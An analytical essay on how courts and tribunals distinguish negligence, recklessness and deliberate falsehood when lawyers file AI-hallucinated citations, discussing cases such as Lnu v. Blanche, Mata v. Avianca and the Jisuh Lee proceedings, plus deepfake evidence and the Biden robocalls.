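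Repeating the error after such a notice is hard to excuse. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, the lawyer in *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier* cited many of the fake cases after being alerted to the problem. The lawyer could no longer claim ignorance of the risk for those citations, though the notice doesn't show what the lawyer knew when making the earlier ones.

An office ban on AI can help either side. It shows that management understood the danger, but it also gives a supervisor some reason to believe that staff did not use AI. That reason is stronger if the office enforced the ban.

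Some courts require a certificate that can later serve as evidence. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, describes a rule that requires every brief in Nebraska's federal trial court to state either that the drafters used no generative AI or that a human signatory verified the generated text. Such a certificate is easier to test than a statement about what someone believed, because it describes what they did.

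### The explanation in *Lnu v. Blanche*

The signer's explanation usually comes last, often in reply to a show-cause order, so investigators can compare it with all the evidence they already have. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, this comparison led to a finding of actual knowledge and, as a result, two six-month suspensions.

Rounds noticed the two non-existent cases while preparing for oral argument and told Sethi, who had signed the filing. In a motion to correct the "typographical errors", Sethi supplied two real cases that he said he had meant to cite.

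| Citation in the brief | Supposed original |
|---|---|
| "Eduardo v. Garland", volume 28, page 742 (2022) | *Udo v. Garland*, volume 32, page 1198 (2022) |
| "Lay v. Holder", volume 729, page 962 (2013) | *Lai v. Holder*, volume 764, page 1098 (2014) |

The names in each pair are somewhat alike, but the volume and page numbers differ, and only the first pair share a year. The lawyers suggested that someone had copied part of a citation from an old brief or mistyped one. The Ninth Circuit could not see how either mistake would turn the real citations into the false ones.

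The court then read the supposed originals. Sethi had cited "Eduardo" for the claim that reports on conditions in a country can corroborate an applicant's fear of persecution. *Udo* mentions such reports once, to distinguish an earlier case. He had cited "Lay" on affidavits from witnesses who could not appear, a subject *Lai* does not discuss. His motion also asked to change "affidavits" to "corroboration", which brought the sentence closer to *Lai*, but it left a second reference to affidavits later in the brief unchanged. The judges inferred that the two men had looked for the nearest real cases to hide where the false ones came from.

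Rounds conceded at the hearing that no licensed lawyer had read the cases. The court said this practice created an "inherent risk" of citing fake cases. From these points, it concluded that both men knew when Sethi filed the motion that the errors were not typographical.

The court separately considered Rounds's denials of AI use, which he had abandoned within minutes. It reasoned that even if he did not yet know that the drafter had used AI, he could not have known that the drafter had not. The lawyers replied that their firm banned AI. The court called the ban irrelevant and noted that they had not attached a written copy of it.

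### Whether the inference holds

The comparison of citations is good evidence of knowledge. Sethi had to put each invented citation next to its replacement to write his motion, so he can hardly have missed the differences. He also had time to find a better explanation. The show-cause order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), pointed out that his motion did not explain how such significant errors had occurred, but his response offered no mechanism that could explain them.

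Other parts of the reasoning are weaker. A lawyer who never reads the cases runs a serious risk, but he is also less likely to know what is in the brief. The court also dismissed the AI ban too quickly. If the two men thought their staff obeyed it, they had a reason to look for another explanation, and people can persuade themselves of a poor one. The copying theory even has some support, because "Eduardo", with the same volume and page, also appeared in another of Sethi's briefs. Someone may have copied it from one to the other, although that would not explain where it first came from.

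The order also doesn't consistently distinguish knowledge from lesser fault. One example is the phrase "knowingly or recklessly". Another is its treatment of Rounds's later analysis of *Udo*, which it describes as "either grossly incompetent or knowingly deceptive" but still counts towards the inference of knowledge. An analysis that may be merely incompetent cannot add much to that inference.

Whether Rounds's denial was knowingly false or reckless depends on what "AI was not used" meant. If it meant "I know that nobody used AI", it was knowingly false, because he knew he did not have that certainty. If it meant "I believe that nobody used AI", it was probably reckless. The court chose the first meaning, which is reasonable for an unqualified answer repeated three times to a panel of judges.

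Recklessness seems clear on this evidence. Knowledge is more likely than not, but it is less certain that the proof was clear and convincing, and the order does not state which standard the court applied. Neither lawyer requested an evidentiary hearing. The order also does not mention any drafts, chat logs or testimony from the law graduate who wrote the brief, which might have settled the question of knowledge.

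Another court accepted a denial from a lawyer who was a former chief immigration judge, in *Dec v. Mullin*. *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief* (Bott, 2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit said two non-existent cases and a false quotation can be "tell-tale signs" of AI, but found her denial "plausible". Similar errors can therefore lead to quite different findings, depending on whether the judges believe the explanation.

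### *Matter of Sethi*

Lawyers need separate permission to appear before the immigration courts, and the government soon asked the Board of Immigration Appeals to suspend Sethi there too because the Ninth Circuit had suspended him. He told the Board that there was a substantial dispute about whether he had knowingly lacked candour, and asked for a hearing.

The regulations made this difficult because another court's suspension order creates a presumption that discipline should follow. The lawyer can rebut it only by showing that the earlier proceeding denied him due process, that its proof of misconduct was so weak that the Board could not in good conscience accept the result, or that discipline would be gravely unjust. Sethi relied partly on the second ground, which the regulations call an "infirmity of proof".

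Writing for the Board in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*, Appellate Immigration Judge Mullane (2026) held that Sethi had not rebutted the presumption. The Board suspended him for six months, backdated the suspension to match the Ninth Circuit's, and allowed for reconsideration if that court granted him relief. It issued the decision in September and designated it as a precedent on 1 October.

Without this rule, a suspended lawyer could demand a new trial from every body that licenses him. But the rule gives great weight to the first finding, even when a court has inferred knowledge from documents without a hearing. A lawyer who wants to contest what he knew should ask for a hearing when the first show-cause order arrives, because he may not get another chance.

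### When nobody proves that AI was involved

Nwaubani consistently denied using AI and said he had found his sources through LexisNexis, Westlaw and Google. The first two now offer generative AI features, and Google searches can return AI answers, so he may have used AI without knowing it and denied it sincerely.

His explanations were no better than Sethi's. He said he had meant to cite real cases with similar names, but those cases had materially different citations and little to do with his appeal, including one about an injury at a horse farm. He said the invented Supreme Court case he cited should have been *Nationwide Mutual v. Darden*, which is about employee benefits, but he then left *Darden* out of his corrected brief.

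The Fourth Circuit publicly admonished the attorney without deciding whether he had used AI. The professional rule it applied prohibits conduct that seriously interferes with the administration of justice, and a brief full of non-existent cases does that however it was produced. The judges found that a reasonable attorney would have discovered the errors.

This approach avoids a difficult finding about the lawyer's state of mind, but it also leaves open whether he lied to the court. The Ninth Circuit recognised this difficulty in *Lnu*, saying that AI use was irrelevant except to the duty of candour. If a lawyer has told a court that he did not use AI, someone has to find out whether he did before deciding whether he lied.

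The Nebraska Supreme Court faced the same problem in a divorce appeal, decided in March 2026. Greg Lake's brief contained 57 errors in 63 citations, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use in state Supreme Court* (2026). He denied using AI and gave several other explanations. The Nebraska Supreme Court's *Prososki v. Regan* compares them with the brief and the court's records:

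- He blamed copying and pasting from Westlaw. This could explain a handful of slightly wrong references, but not invented quotations or cases that never existed.
- He said that his laptop screen had cracked on the day the brief was due, leaving him without a computer for five days. The court's records show that he filed a replacement brief the next day.
- He said that he had filed the wrong draft and had tried to submit the correct one a day later. The replacement added a missing section and changed nothing else.

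The court found Lake's story about the wrong draft not credible, struck out the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred him for discipline. It said its analysis would be the same whether or not he had used AI.

Its treatment of knowledge is less convincing. The court admitted it was unclear whether Lake knowingly made the false statements, but held that failing to review a brief adequately satisfies the knowledge requirement. This treats carelessness as knowledge and removes most of the difference between lying to a court and failing to check. The court could have made a better argument from how Lake responded once he had been told exactly what was wrong. In August 2025, his opponent filed a motion that included a chart of false citations. Lake's request to file a corrected brief addressed only a few of them, and he conceded the rest only when the judges questioned him.

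Lake later changed his account. According to a local television report relayed by Vaquill, he first admitted that he had used AI in April 2026, in an affidavit opposing a temporary suspension. The court suspended him anyway. The judges had been right to distrust his explanations, but his admission does not establish that he knew the cases were false when he filed them.

### When carelessness looks like concealment

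A careless lawyer and a dishonest one can leave the same evidence. Both file invented cases they have not read. When a judge questions them, either may give a confused answer, deny using AI or blame a typing error. The dishonest lawyer does this to hide a lie, but the careless one may do it out of shame or fear of losing her licence. Mach (2026), in *‘Out of character’*, describes an Ontario lawyer with no disciplinary record in a 30-year career who lied about using ChatGPT.

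When careless filers greatly outnumber dishonest ones, a false explanation is weak evidence of what someone knew at the time of filing. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 lawyers file invented cases, that ten of them know the cases are invented, and that nine of those ten lie when questioned. If a third of the 90 careless lawyers also panic and lie, only nine of the 39 liars knew the cases were false when they filed them.

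But courts often don't need to look back that far, because a false explanation is misconduct in its own right. The Ninth Circuit based its candour finding on what Sethi and Rounds said after discovering the errors. Ohio's Supreme Court likewise suspended a lawyer indefinitely in November 2026, partly for being dishonest about four hallucinated cases, as Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports. Carelessness is also less likely to account for a false explanation, because by then the lawyer knows which citations are in question and has had time to look them up.

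That answers the objection when the signer is accused of lying about the error. But to treat the original filing as deliberate, an investigator needs evidence from before the filing, such as a failed database search, a warning from a colleague or a chat in which the signer learned that the case was invented.

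## Telling negligence from recklessness

Most people who file a false citation have not checked it, and a missing check looks the same whether they were negligent or reckless. They were reckless only if they were aware of a serious risk that the citation was false. They often say they did not know an AI tool could invent cases. Judges have become much less patient with this excuse since 2023, though they rarely say whether they disbelieve it or no longer consider it good enough.

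### The excuse from 2023 to 2025

When AI tools were new, it was easy to believe that a user didn't know they could invent sources. ChatGPT had been available for about three months when Steven Schwartz used it to research a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, and he testified that he had not thought it could make up cases. The judge objected most to Schwartz and his colleague standing by the fake opinions after the court had questioned whether they existed.

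Jae Lee, a lawyer in *Park v. Kim*, which the Second Circuit decided in January 2024, cited two decisions in her reply brief, one of which did not exist. The court quotes her explanation in its opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings Based on AI-Hallucinated Case*. She said she had spent considerable time looking for a case on compensation for injured workers with no record of earnings and had found nothing. She then asked ChatGPT, which she said had given her reliable information before, including on where to find a key for antique furniture. She also suggested that the court advise lawyers to be careful with the technology.

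The judges replied that a lawyer needs no special rule to know that her filings must be accurate. They concluded that Lee had apparently "made no inquiry" into whether her argument was valid, which falls short of what Rule 11 requires, and referred her to the court's grievance panel. That conclusion requires only negligence, and the court did not discuss what she knew about ChatGPT.

Some evidence suggested that she was reckless. She filed the final version of the brief less than three months after the widely reported sanctions in *Mata*. Stronger evidence was that she had looked for the case herself and failed to find it, so she had a specific reason for doubt when a chatbot produced one. But someone who trusted the tool might have concluded that it was better at searching than she was.

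Ignorance could still be a full excuse where a court required bad faith. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), Donald Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen had given his own lawyer three invented cases from Google's Bard chatbot, which he said he had mistaken for a kind of search engine. The judge imposed no sanctions because the evidence did not establish bad faith. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that ethics guidance has substantially eroded this excuse since then, citing the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 and similar guidance from Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina.

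By mid-2025 some judges were openly scornful. A bankruptcy judge in Illinois wrote in *In re Martin*, excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy, that any lawyer unaware of the danger "is living in a cloud". He pointed out that the US Chief Justice had devoted his 2023 annual report to the risks of AI in the legal profession.

A California appeals court was gentler that September in *Noland v. Land of the Free*. Amir Mostafavi's opening brief contained 23 quotations from cases, 21 of them fabricated. He said he had not known that AI could fabricate legal authority and had not meant to deceive anyone. The judges took him "at his word" but still sanctioned him. Their opinion, reprinted in full in APTA's *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025), treats an appeal as frivolous if it has a negligible legal foundation, whatever the lawyer believed.

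The court also held Mostafavi's ignorance against him. California's rule on competence covers the risks of relevant technology, the State Bar had published a warning in November 2023, and "even a superficial review of the literature" would have alerted him. But his good faith reduced his sanction. The court called the $10,000 amount "conservative" and explained that he had acted unintentionally and shown remorse.

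This is effectively a finding of negligence, and a sensible one. Years of publicity show that a reasonable lawyer would have known about the risk, but they are weaker evidence that Mostafavi knew. But the court could have pressed him harder, because he had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and so had probably seen several companies' warnings that their tools make mistakes.

### Ignorance in 2026

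In *Dec v. Mullin*, which the Seventh Circuit decided in March 2026, the lawyer denied using AI, writing that she was "way too technologically challenged" to attempt it. She said she had "presumably copied and pasted" the passage from an older brief that she could no longer find, and that immigration enforcement in Chicago had greatly increased her firm's caseload at the time. The court found her denial plausible because the errors were few and mainly supported a standard of review that nobody disputed. It accepted that she had not made the false citations "knowingly or intentionally" but admonished her.

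The court's wording rules out deliberate falsehood but not recklessness or negligence. Negligence fits her account better, because if she thought she was copying from a brief that a lawyer had already checked, what she had heard about AI hardly matters.

Two months later the same court fined another immigration lawyer $5,000. Sawicki's *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's fabrications had "riddled" two of the lawyer's briefs. He admitted filing the brief without reviewing it, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026). His failure to check would be reckless only if he also knew, or at least suspected, how his colleague had written the brief.

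Stephen Aarons used ChatGPT while appealing a client's murder conviction in *State v. Sandoval*. He gave it a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) describes how the tool invented four witnesses, two of them police officers, and attributed false testimony to real people. Aarons admitted using ChatGPT but said he had not understood how much AI could hallucinate. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that one justice asked him, "Counsel, do you watch the news?"

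In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held him in direct contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to the state's disciplinary board. He had admitted signing the brief without verifying its facts or law, and not telling his client about the problem. The court also found "a lack of remorse and a lack of concern for his client". The justices did not need to decide how much he had known to rule on these grounds.

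Aarons says he misjudged the degree of the risk, which concedes that he knew there was one, and that knowledge is a large part of what recklessness requires. But most of the news stories were about invented cases. A lawyer could have read dozens of them and still assumed that a tool given the transcript would not make up a witness. If Aarons believed that, he was negligent about the testimony, though he may still have been reckless about two New Mexico decisions that his brief misrepresented.

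Abhishek Kumar, a foreign lawyer registered to work in England, seems to have gone from negligence to recklessness within a month. *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026) was the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's first case about AI citations. Kumar was defending himself against a disciplinary charge that followed his conviction for employing someone with no right to work. On 12 March he filed an answer, written with AI, that cited four real cases, two with the wrong references and two for points they do not support.

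On 8 April the regulator pointed out the errors and directed Kumar to *Ayinde*. He replied the next day with another AI-drafted email. It misdescribed some of the same cases and quoted passages that the regulator could not find in the judgment he cited.

Kumar said he had not known about recent warnings about AI research tools, lacked the expertise to verify their output, and thought that *Ayinde* did not apply to foreign lawyers. He attributed his errors to recklessness, exhaustion and ill health, but also called them "technological negligence". The tribunal adopted neither label. The regulator had not alleged dishonesty, and the tribunal found that he had misled it and lacked integrity. It rated his culpability "very high" because he had repeated the conduct after someone had explained what was wrong, and struck him off.

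The dates are a better guide than Kumar's labels to whether he was negligent or reckless. The tribunal found that he had begun using AI "without giving any proper thought to the consequences", which describes a person who has not noticed a risk. By 9 April he could no longer say he hadn't noticed it. His claim that he could not verify the output makes the second message worse, because a person who knows he cannot verify a citation also knows he is taking a risk when he sends it. An Ontario tribunal has used the phrase "reckless reliance", which fits that message well.

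### How often the tools are wrong

Recklessness requires a serious risk, so it matters how often AI tools produce false material. The best-known figures for legal research come from *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024). They put just over 200 legal questions to commercial research tools between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research did so on 33%.

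The Ninth Circuit cited this study in *Lnu v. Blanche* but reversed the two main figures. The passage reproduced in Spill's *Ninth Circuit on AI Hallucinations* gives Westlaw 17% and Lexis 33%. A lawyer who relied on the court's version would have thought Westlaw was safer than Lexis, when the study found the opposite.

These are rates per answer, so they do not measure how likely any one citation is to be false. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more room for a mistake. Checking that a cited case exists would not expose many of the mistakes. For example, Westlaw's tool cited a California case as finding a ban on running a grocery store potentially unenforceable, when the court decided the opposite.

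The products have changed since 2024, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* advises caution in applying that year's results to the current versions. It also notes that a lawyer produced the faulty brief in *United States v. Farris* using Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025.

Later tests measure different things. In Demir's multiple-choice test of October 2026, six generative models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the 1,670 questions from which he had removed the correct one. Those rates apply when the tool has no correct answer to give, as in Lee's situation in *Park*. Demir also cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall, so a newer model is not necessarily safer to use for citations.

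A signer would also need to know the chance that a particular citation in her brief is false. That chance varies with the tool, the question and how she asked it, so the calculations below use invented rates.

### Twenty unchecked citations

Suppose a brief contains *n* unchecked citations, each with an independent probability *p* of being false. The chance that all of them are sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one is false is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

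| Unchecked citations | Chance of at least one false citation if 2% are false | Chance if 0.2% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 33% | 4% |
| 200 | 98% | 33% |

Errors probably cluster in practice. The *Noland* court quoted another judge's observation that hallucinations are more likely when few or no authorities clearly support what the user wants. If false citations cluster, fewer briefs will contain one than the formula predicts, but those that do will contain more of them. A lawyer who relies on the average rate may also underestimate the risk where it is highest, on the points for which she most needs a case.

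The table helps to test the argument that failing to check is less blameworthy when the tools are better. In 2024, the *Iovino Response to Show Cause Order* made an early version of this argument, pleading a lawyer's "good-faith reliance" on paid research tools, including Westlaw and Lexis products. The argument has some force. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the risk of at least one error in a brief with 20 unchecked citations falls from one in three to one in 25. A lawyer who knows this might honestly regard the risk as trivial, and it would then be hard to prove that she consciously disregarded a substantial one.

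She could still be negligent, because reasonable care also depends on how much effort a check takes and what it might prevent. Looking up 20 citations takes perhaps 20 minutes, which is little effort to remove a one-in-25 chance of citing a non-existent case to a judge. A lawyer who files 25 such briefs unchecked in a year has a 63% chance of filing at least one false citation.

The argument would succeed once AI tools were dependable enough. Nobody expects lawyers to compare a database's copy of a judgment with the court's original, and the judge in *Gharavi v. Google* did not punish a lawyer who had relied on Bloomberg Law's report of a case. AI tools may eventually become that dependable about whether a case exists. They will probably take longer to become as dependable about what a case decided, and until then lawyers have to read the case.

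Other people worry that good tools make users stop checking. Restrepo and colleagues argue that a long run of correct output increases the danger, because the user relaxes just before a fabrication appears. Their evidence is a highly simplified mathematical model of how an AI system chooses its words. They assigned the model's numbers themselves and did not observe any lawyers. Lee's trust in ChatGPT after it helped with her furniture key is at least consistent with their argument.

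If they are right, the effect could cancel out a big improvement in accuracy. A lawyer who uses the tool with the 2% error rate and properly checks 18 of her 20 citations has about a 4% risk of filing a false one, because she leaves two unchecked. If she then switches to the tool with the 0.2% rate and stops checking altogether, her risk is still about 4%.

Complacency also makes recklessness harder to prove. A lawyer who no longer thinks about the risk is not consciously disregarding it, so under the subjective test she may be only negligent. Decision-makers should be slow to accept that someone who used to check had stopped thinking about the risk. Her old habit is evidence that she understood why checking was necessary, and she probably remembers giving it up.

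### Questions that separate the two categories

Five questions help to establish whether a signer was aware of the risk:

- Did she know that the text came from an AI tool? If she thought that it came from a colleague's research or an old brief, general warnings about AI gave her little reason to doubt it.
- Had she learned that such tools invent this kind of material? She may have known about invented cases but not about invented testimony.
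- Did anything cast doubt on this particular citation? A failed search or a letter from the other side can turn a general risk into a specific one.
- What did she think made the citation safe? If she sincerely believed that someone else had checked it, she may have been careless to rely on them, but she was not ignoring a risk she had seen.
- Why did she not check? "It never occurred to me" describes negligence. "I ran out of time" suggests that she thought about checking and decided to file without it, which is closer to recklessness.

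If the answers are evenly balanced, the finding should be negligence, because anyone who alleges that a person knew of a risk has to prove it.

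## Telling recklessness from deliberate falsehood

A signer who has not checked a citation seldom knows that it is false, so courts rarely find that the original filing was a lie. Most findings of deliberate falsehood concern a second statement, made to explain where the first came from. Suppose the judge in the landlord case cannot find the decision and asks the partner about it. In citing the case, she repeated the tool's statement about the law, but if she now says she found it in a library, she is describing her own conduct and knows whether that is true without looking anything up.

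A few people know that a statement is false when they submit it. The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000 over use of fake AI-generated* (2026) describes a man who represented himself in a property dispute after his divorce. He learned from a lawyer that four decisions ChatGPT had given him did not exist, and he filed his arguments without removing them. The Quebec Court of Appeal ordered him to pay his ex-wife $1,000.

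A false second statement can also be an honest mistake. The chief constable of West Midlands Police wrongly told British MPs that his force had not used AI, and later said he had believed this was true. It matters whether the speaker had first-hand knowledge, because a lawyer who wrote a brief knows how it was written, while one answering for his staff's work may not. Even so, in *Lnu v. Blanche* the court counted a flat denial against a lawyer who could not have known that it was true.

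### The two lawyers in *Mata*

Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz could not practise in that court. On 15 March 2023, two weeks after the filing, the airline's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases it cited. In April the judge ordered LoDuca to supply copies. LoDuca filed an affidavit that Schwartz had drafted, with excerpts that ChatGPT had made up. Schwartz did not admit where the cases came from until 25 May. The judge wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the two men had admitted what they had done soon after the airline's brief or his own orders.

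Schwartz looked for one of the cases, *Varghese*, but could not find it. He testified that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to access. The judge found that he was aware of a high probability that *Varghese* did not exist and consciously avoided confirming it. It was unclear whether Schwartz had searched before the March brief or only before the April affidavit, and the judge tied this finding to the affidavit. Schwartz was therefore more than careless when he stood by the brief in April, but he may have been merely careless when it was filed.

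Conscious avoidance is a slightly awkward label for a man who had searched for the case. He avoided the next step, such as telephoning the court that had supposedly decided it. The court's clerk later confirmed that it had no record of a party called Varghese since at least 2010.

Schwartz's later accounts made it hard to accept that he had sincerely believed *Varghese* was a real case. He first said ChatGPT had only supplemented his research, then admitted that it *was* his research. In May he presented his screenshots of the chatbot saying the case was real as evidence that it had misled him. In June he said he had asked it about the case only after the judge's order of 4 May, when he already strongly suspected that the case was fake.

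LoDuca had less reason than Schwartz to be suspicious but did more to stay ignorant. He forwarded the airline's brief to Schwartz without reading it, left him to deal with the judge's orders, and signed an affidavit he had never seen in draft. He also told the plainest lie in the case, one unrelated to AI, when he asked for more time and claimed he was on vacation. Schwartz was the one away.

The judge also treated LoDuca's signing of the March brief as bad faith, because LoDuca had made no inquiry and knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law. This reasoning is less persuasive, because Schwartz's inexperience was a reason to expect mistakes but hardly to suspect that a colleague of more than 25 years had cited cases that did not exist. LoDuca had no warning of that until the airline's brief arrived.

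### What other lawyers did when challenged

A text message in a Colorado case from the same spring shows almost exactly when a lawyer went from being careless to being dishonest. Zachariah Crabill had never drafted a motion to set aside a judgment, and he did not read the cases ChatGPT found for him, according to the Presiding Disciplinary Judge's *People v. Zachariah C. Crabill* (2023). On the morning of the hearing, he texted his paralegal, "I think all of my case cites from ChatGPT are garbage," the Denver Gazette reported.

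Law Week Colorado's *Court Opinions* reports that he did not alert the court and, when the judge questioned the cases, blamed a legal intern. Six days later he filed an affidavit admitting that he had used ChatGPT. After the text message he could no longer claim to trust the citations, so his silence was a breach of candour and his remark about the intern was a lie.

Colorado suspended him for a year and a day, but he had to serve only 90 days if he completed probation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *90-Day Suspension of Colorado Lawyer Who Filed ChatGPT-Written Motion with Hallucinated Cases* said the main problem looked like "the coverup" rather than the blind reliance on ChatGPT. The judge in *Couvrette*, the Oregon case, later used the same word.

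In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit identified 21 invented quotations or serious misstatements in a reply brief. The lawyer first attributed them to the versions of the cases she had read online. When the court asked specifically about AI, she said she had used it to organise the brief and make it more readable. The judges found that she had used it to write much of the brief and had then been evasive. They fined her $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had accepted responsibility. A federal judge in California took a similar view that spring, according to Mealey's *Attempts To Hide AI Use Show Bad Faith* (2026), and ordered a lawyer who had tried to hide his use of AI to pay $2,500 and file a declaration in every case in which he appears.

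Ohio's Supreme Court suspended the lawyer Arleesha Wilson indefinitely on 24 November 2026. Court News Ohio reports that a federal judge had told her to produce four cases or explain why she couldn't. She submitted 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At the contempt hearing she offered three other cases, some with slightly different names, before admitting that she had used AI and could not find the original four. The judge fined her $7,500.

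Ohio's disciplinary board found that Wilson had knowingly disobeyed an obligation to the court. That is easier to prove than a knowing falsehood, because it depends on whether she understood the order and not on when she realised that the cases were fake. Her suspension is a poor guide to the penalty she would have received for the fake cases alone, because the complaint covered five client matters and she owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, most of it to a couple who had sued her for malpractice.

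The lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a federal case in Manhattan, is harder to classify as reckless or deliberately dishonest because he kept submitting false citations. According to National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered him to explain the false citations in a motion. He blamed "sophisticated AI hallucination mechanisms" in a document that itself appeared to be AI-generated and contained another false citation. Days before the hearing, he submitted a brief with more false citations, and at the hearing he could not directly answer questions about how he did his research.

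Judge Failla found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith, entered default judgment against his client and ordered him to pay the opponent's fees. That summary doesn't show that he knew any particular new citation was false. He did know that his way of working produced false citations and that a judge was about to question him about it. A person who carries on despite knowing this is at least reckless. Because he changed nothing after such specific warnings and gave evasive answers, it is reasonable to infer conscious avoidance.

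### Jisuh Lee

Jisuh Lee, a sole practitioner in Toronto, was representing a client in an estate dispute. On 1 May 2025 she relied on a factum, or written argument, that cited four cases. Three did not exist, and in the fourth the court had decided the opposite of what she claimed (Thiele, 2026, *Lawyer receives 6-month suspension for misuse of artificial intelligence*). When Justice Frederick Myers asked whether she had used ChatGPT, she said that she had not and that she did not know whether anyone in her office had.

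Myers ordered her to show cause why he should not hold her in contempt. On 9 May she wrote that her staff had used ChatGPT, and a week later she told him that a student had prepared the factum. Sookman (2025) reproduces her apology and Myers's reasons for dropping the proceeding. Myers praised her "immediate and forthright response", held her to a promise to take training, and told her not to bill her client for the motion.

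Lee's story about the student seems to have gained her very little. Myers wrote that it did not really matter whether AI, a clerk or a student had drafted the factum, because Lee had signed and used it without making sure the cases were real. If she had told the truth on 9 May, she would have had to retract her denial in court, but she might well have received much the same leniency.

Lee's regulator, the Law Society of Ontario, asked which member of staff had used ChatGPT. She refused to answer until the Society reminded her that she had no right to refuse. She then admitted that she had written the factum herself and had employed no associate since 2020 and no student since the previous summer. On 30 September she sent Myers an unsolicited letter, which appears in ACTL's *Cases Involving Improper Use of AI in Court Proceedings* (2026), a collection of Canadian decisions. She attributed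 her lies to "fear of the potential consequences and sheer embarrassment".

The Law Society Tribunal suspended her for six months from 17 July 2026, the penalty both sides had proposed, and ordered her to pay $10,000 in costs. It found that she had knowingly deceived the court three times in about two weeks, but had not known the cases were fake when she first relied on them. Mach quotes the tribunal as being "concerned" by her "reckless reliance" on the cases and "extremely troubled" by the later lies, which it called "serious integrity failures".

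Before the tribunal released its reasons, the legal-technology founder Tom Macintosh Zheng warned in Law Times' *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license after finding she lied* against assuming that misusing AI warrants a six-month suspension by itself, and the reasons suggest that he was right.

The word "reckless" fits badly with the tribunal's other findings. The tribunal accepted that Lee had little or no experience with ChatGPT, and she said she had never heard of hallucinations until Myers questioned her. If that is true, she was negligent rather than reckless under the subjective test. But some evidence suggests she was reckless. She was short of time and filed at the last minute, and her factum did not include a certificate that every authority in it was authentic, which Ontario has required since 2024. She may have left the certificate out because she knew she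 had not checked the authorities, or because she did not know about the rule.

Lee's letter also revived the contempt case. In October 2025 Myers ordered her to answer for lying to him in the first proceeding, and he referred the prosecution to Ontario's attorney general. Escott's *From hallucination to indictment* (2025) quotes Myers's explanation that "the procedural context and the quality of the acts are very different". Lee wanted to confess without hiring a lawyer. WeirFoulds' *The Saga of Ko v. Li* (2025) reports that this left Myers in a "procedural quandary", and he appointed a criminal defence lawyer to advise the court on how to proceed fairly.

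The Crown wants to punish Lee for the original filing as well as the lies. It argues that her failure to check her citations was "indifference akin to recklessness", according to Law Times' *Toronto lawyer faces criminal contempt proceedings after admitting to misleading court*. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *United Nurses of Alberta v. Alberta* (1992) that recklessness can be enough for criminal contempt when someone publicly defies a court order, which may explain the Crown's wording. If the court accepts the argument, a lawyer in Ontario could commit a crime by filing unchecked citations, even if she admitted this as soon as anyone asked.

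By January 2026, Lee had hired lawyers and the court had renamed the case *His Majesty the King v. Jisuh Lee*, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Ko v. Li*. The contempt case was still open in late July, and the Law Gazette expected a hearing later in the year.

### Deception from the start

Lee and the other lawyers passed on a falsehood generated by an AI tool, then added falsehoods of their own. Someone who uses AI to manufacture evidence does both in the same act.

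In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025), a housing dispute in California, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted video testimony that appeared to come from a real witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the voice was monotone and that the face twitched and repeated its expressions. She concluded that the video was a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person, and dismissed the case permanently. She considered referring the plaintiffs for prosecution but thought that too severe.

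Intent is easier to infer from a deepfake than from an invented citation. A chatbot can include a false case in its answer to an honest question, but it will not make a video of a particular witness unless somebody asks for one. That still leaves doubt about whether the person who filed the video made it or knew how it was made. In one deepfake case, the plaintiffs asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that she had suspected AI without proving it, and she refused. As the technology improves, judges will find such videos harder to spot by eye and will have to rely more on the original file and on questioning the witness.

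The New Hampshire robocalls show that an obvious intention to deceive may not be the intention a crime requires. Two days before the state's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls. He had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software, and the calls displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

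The US Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million under a law against displaying a false caller number with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. New Hampshire prosecuted him on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 lesser counts of impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all 22 in June 2025.

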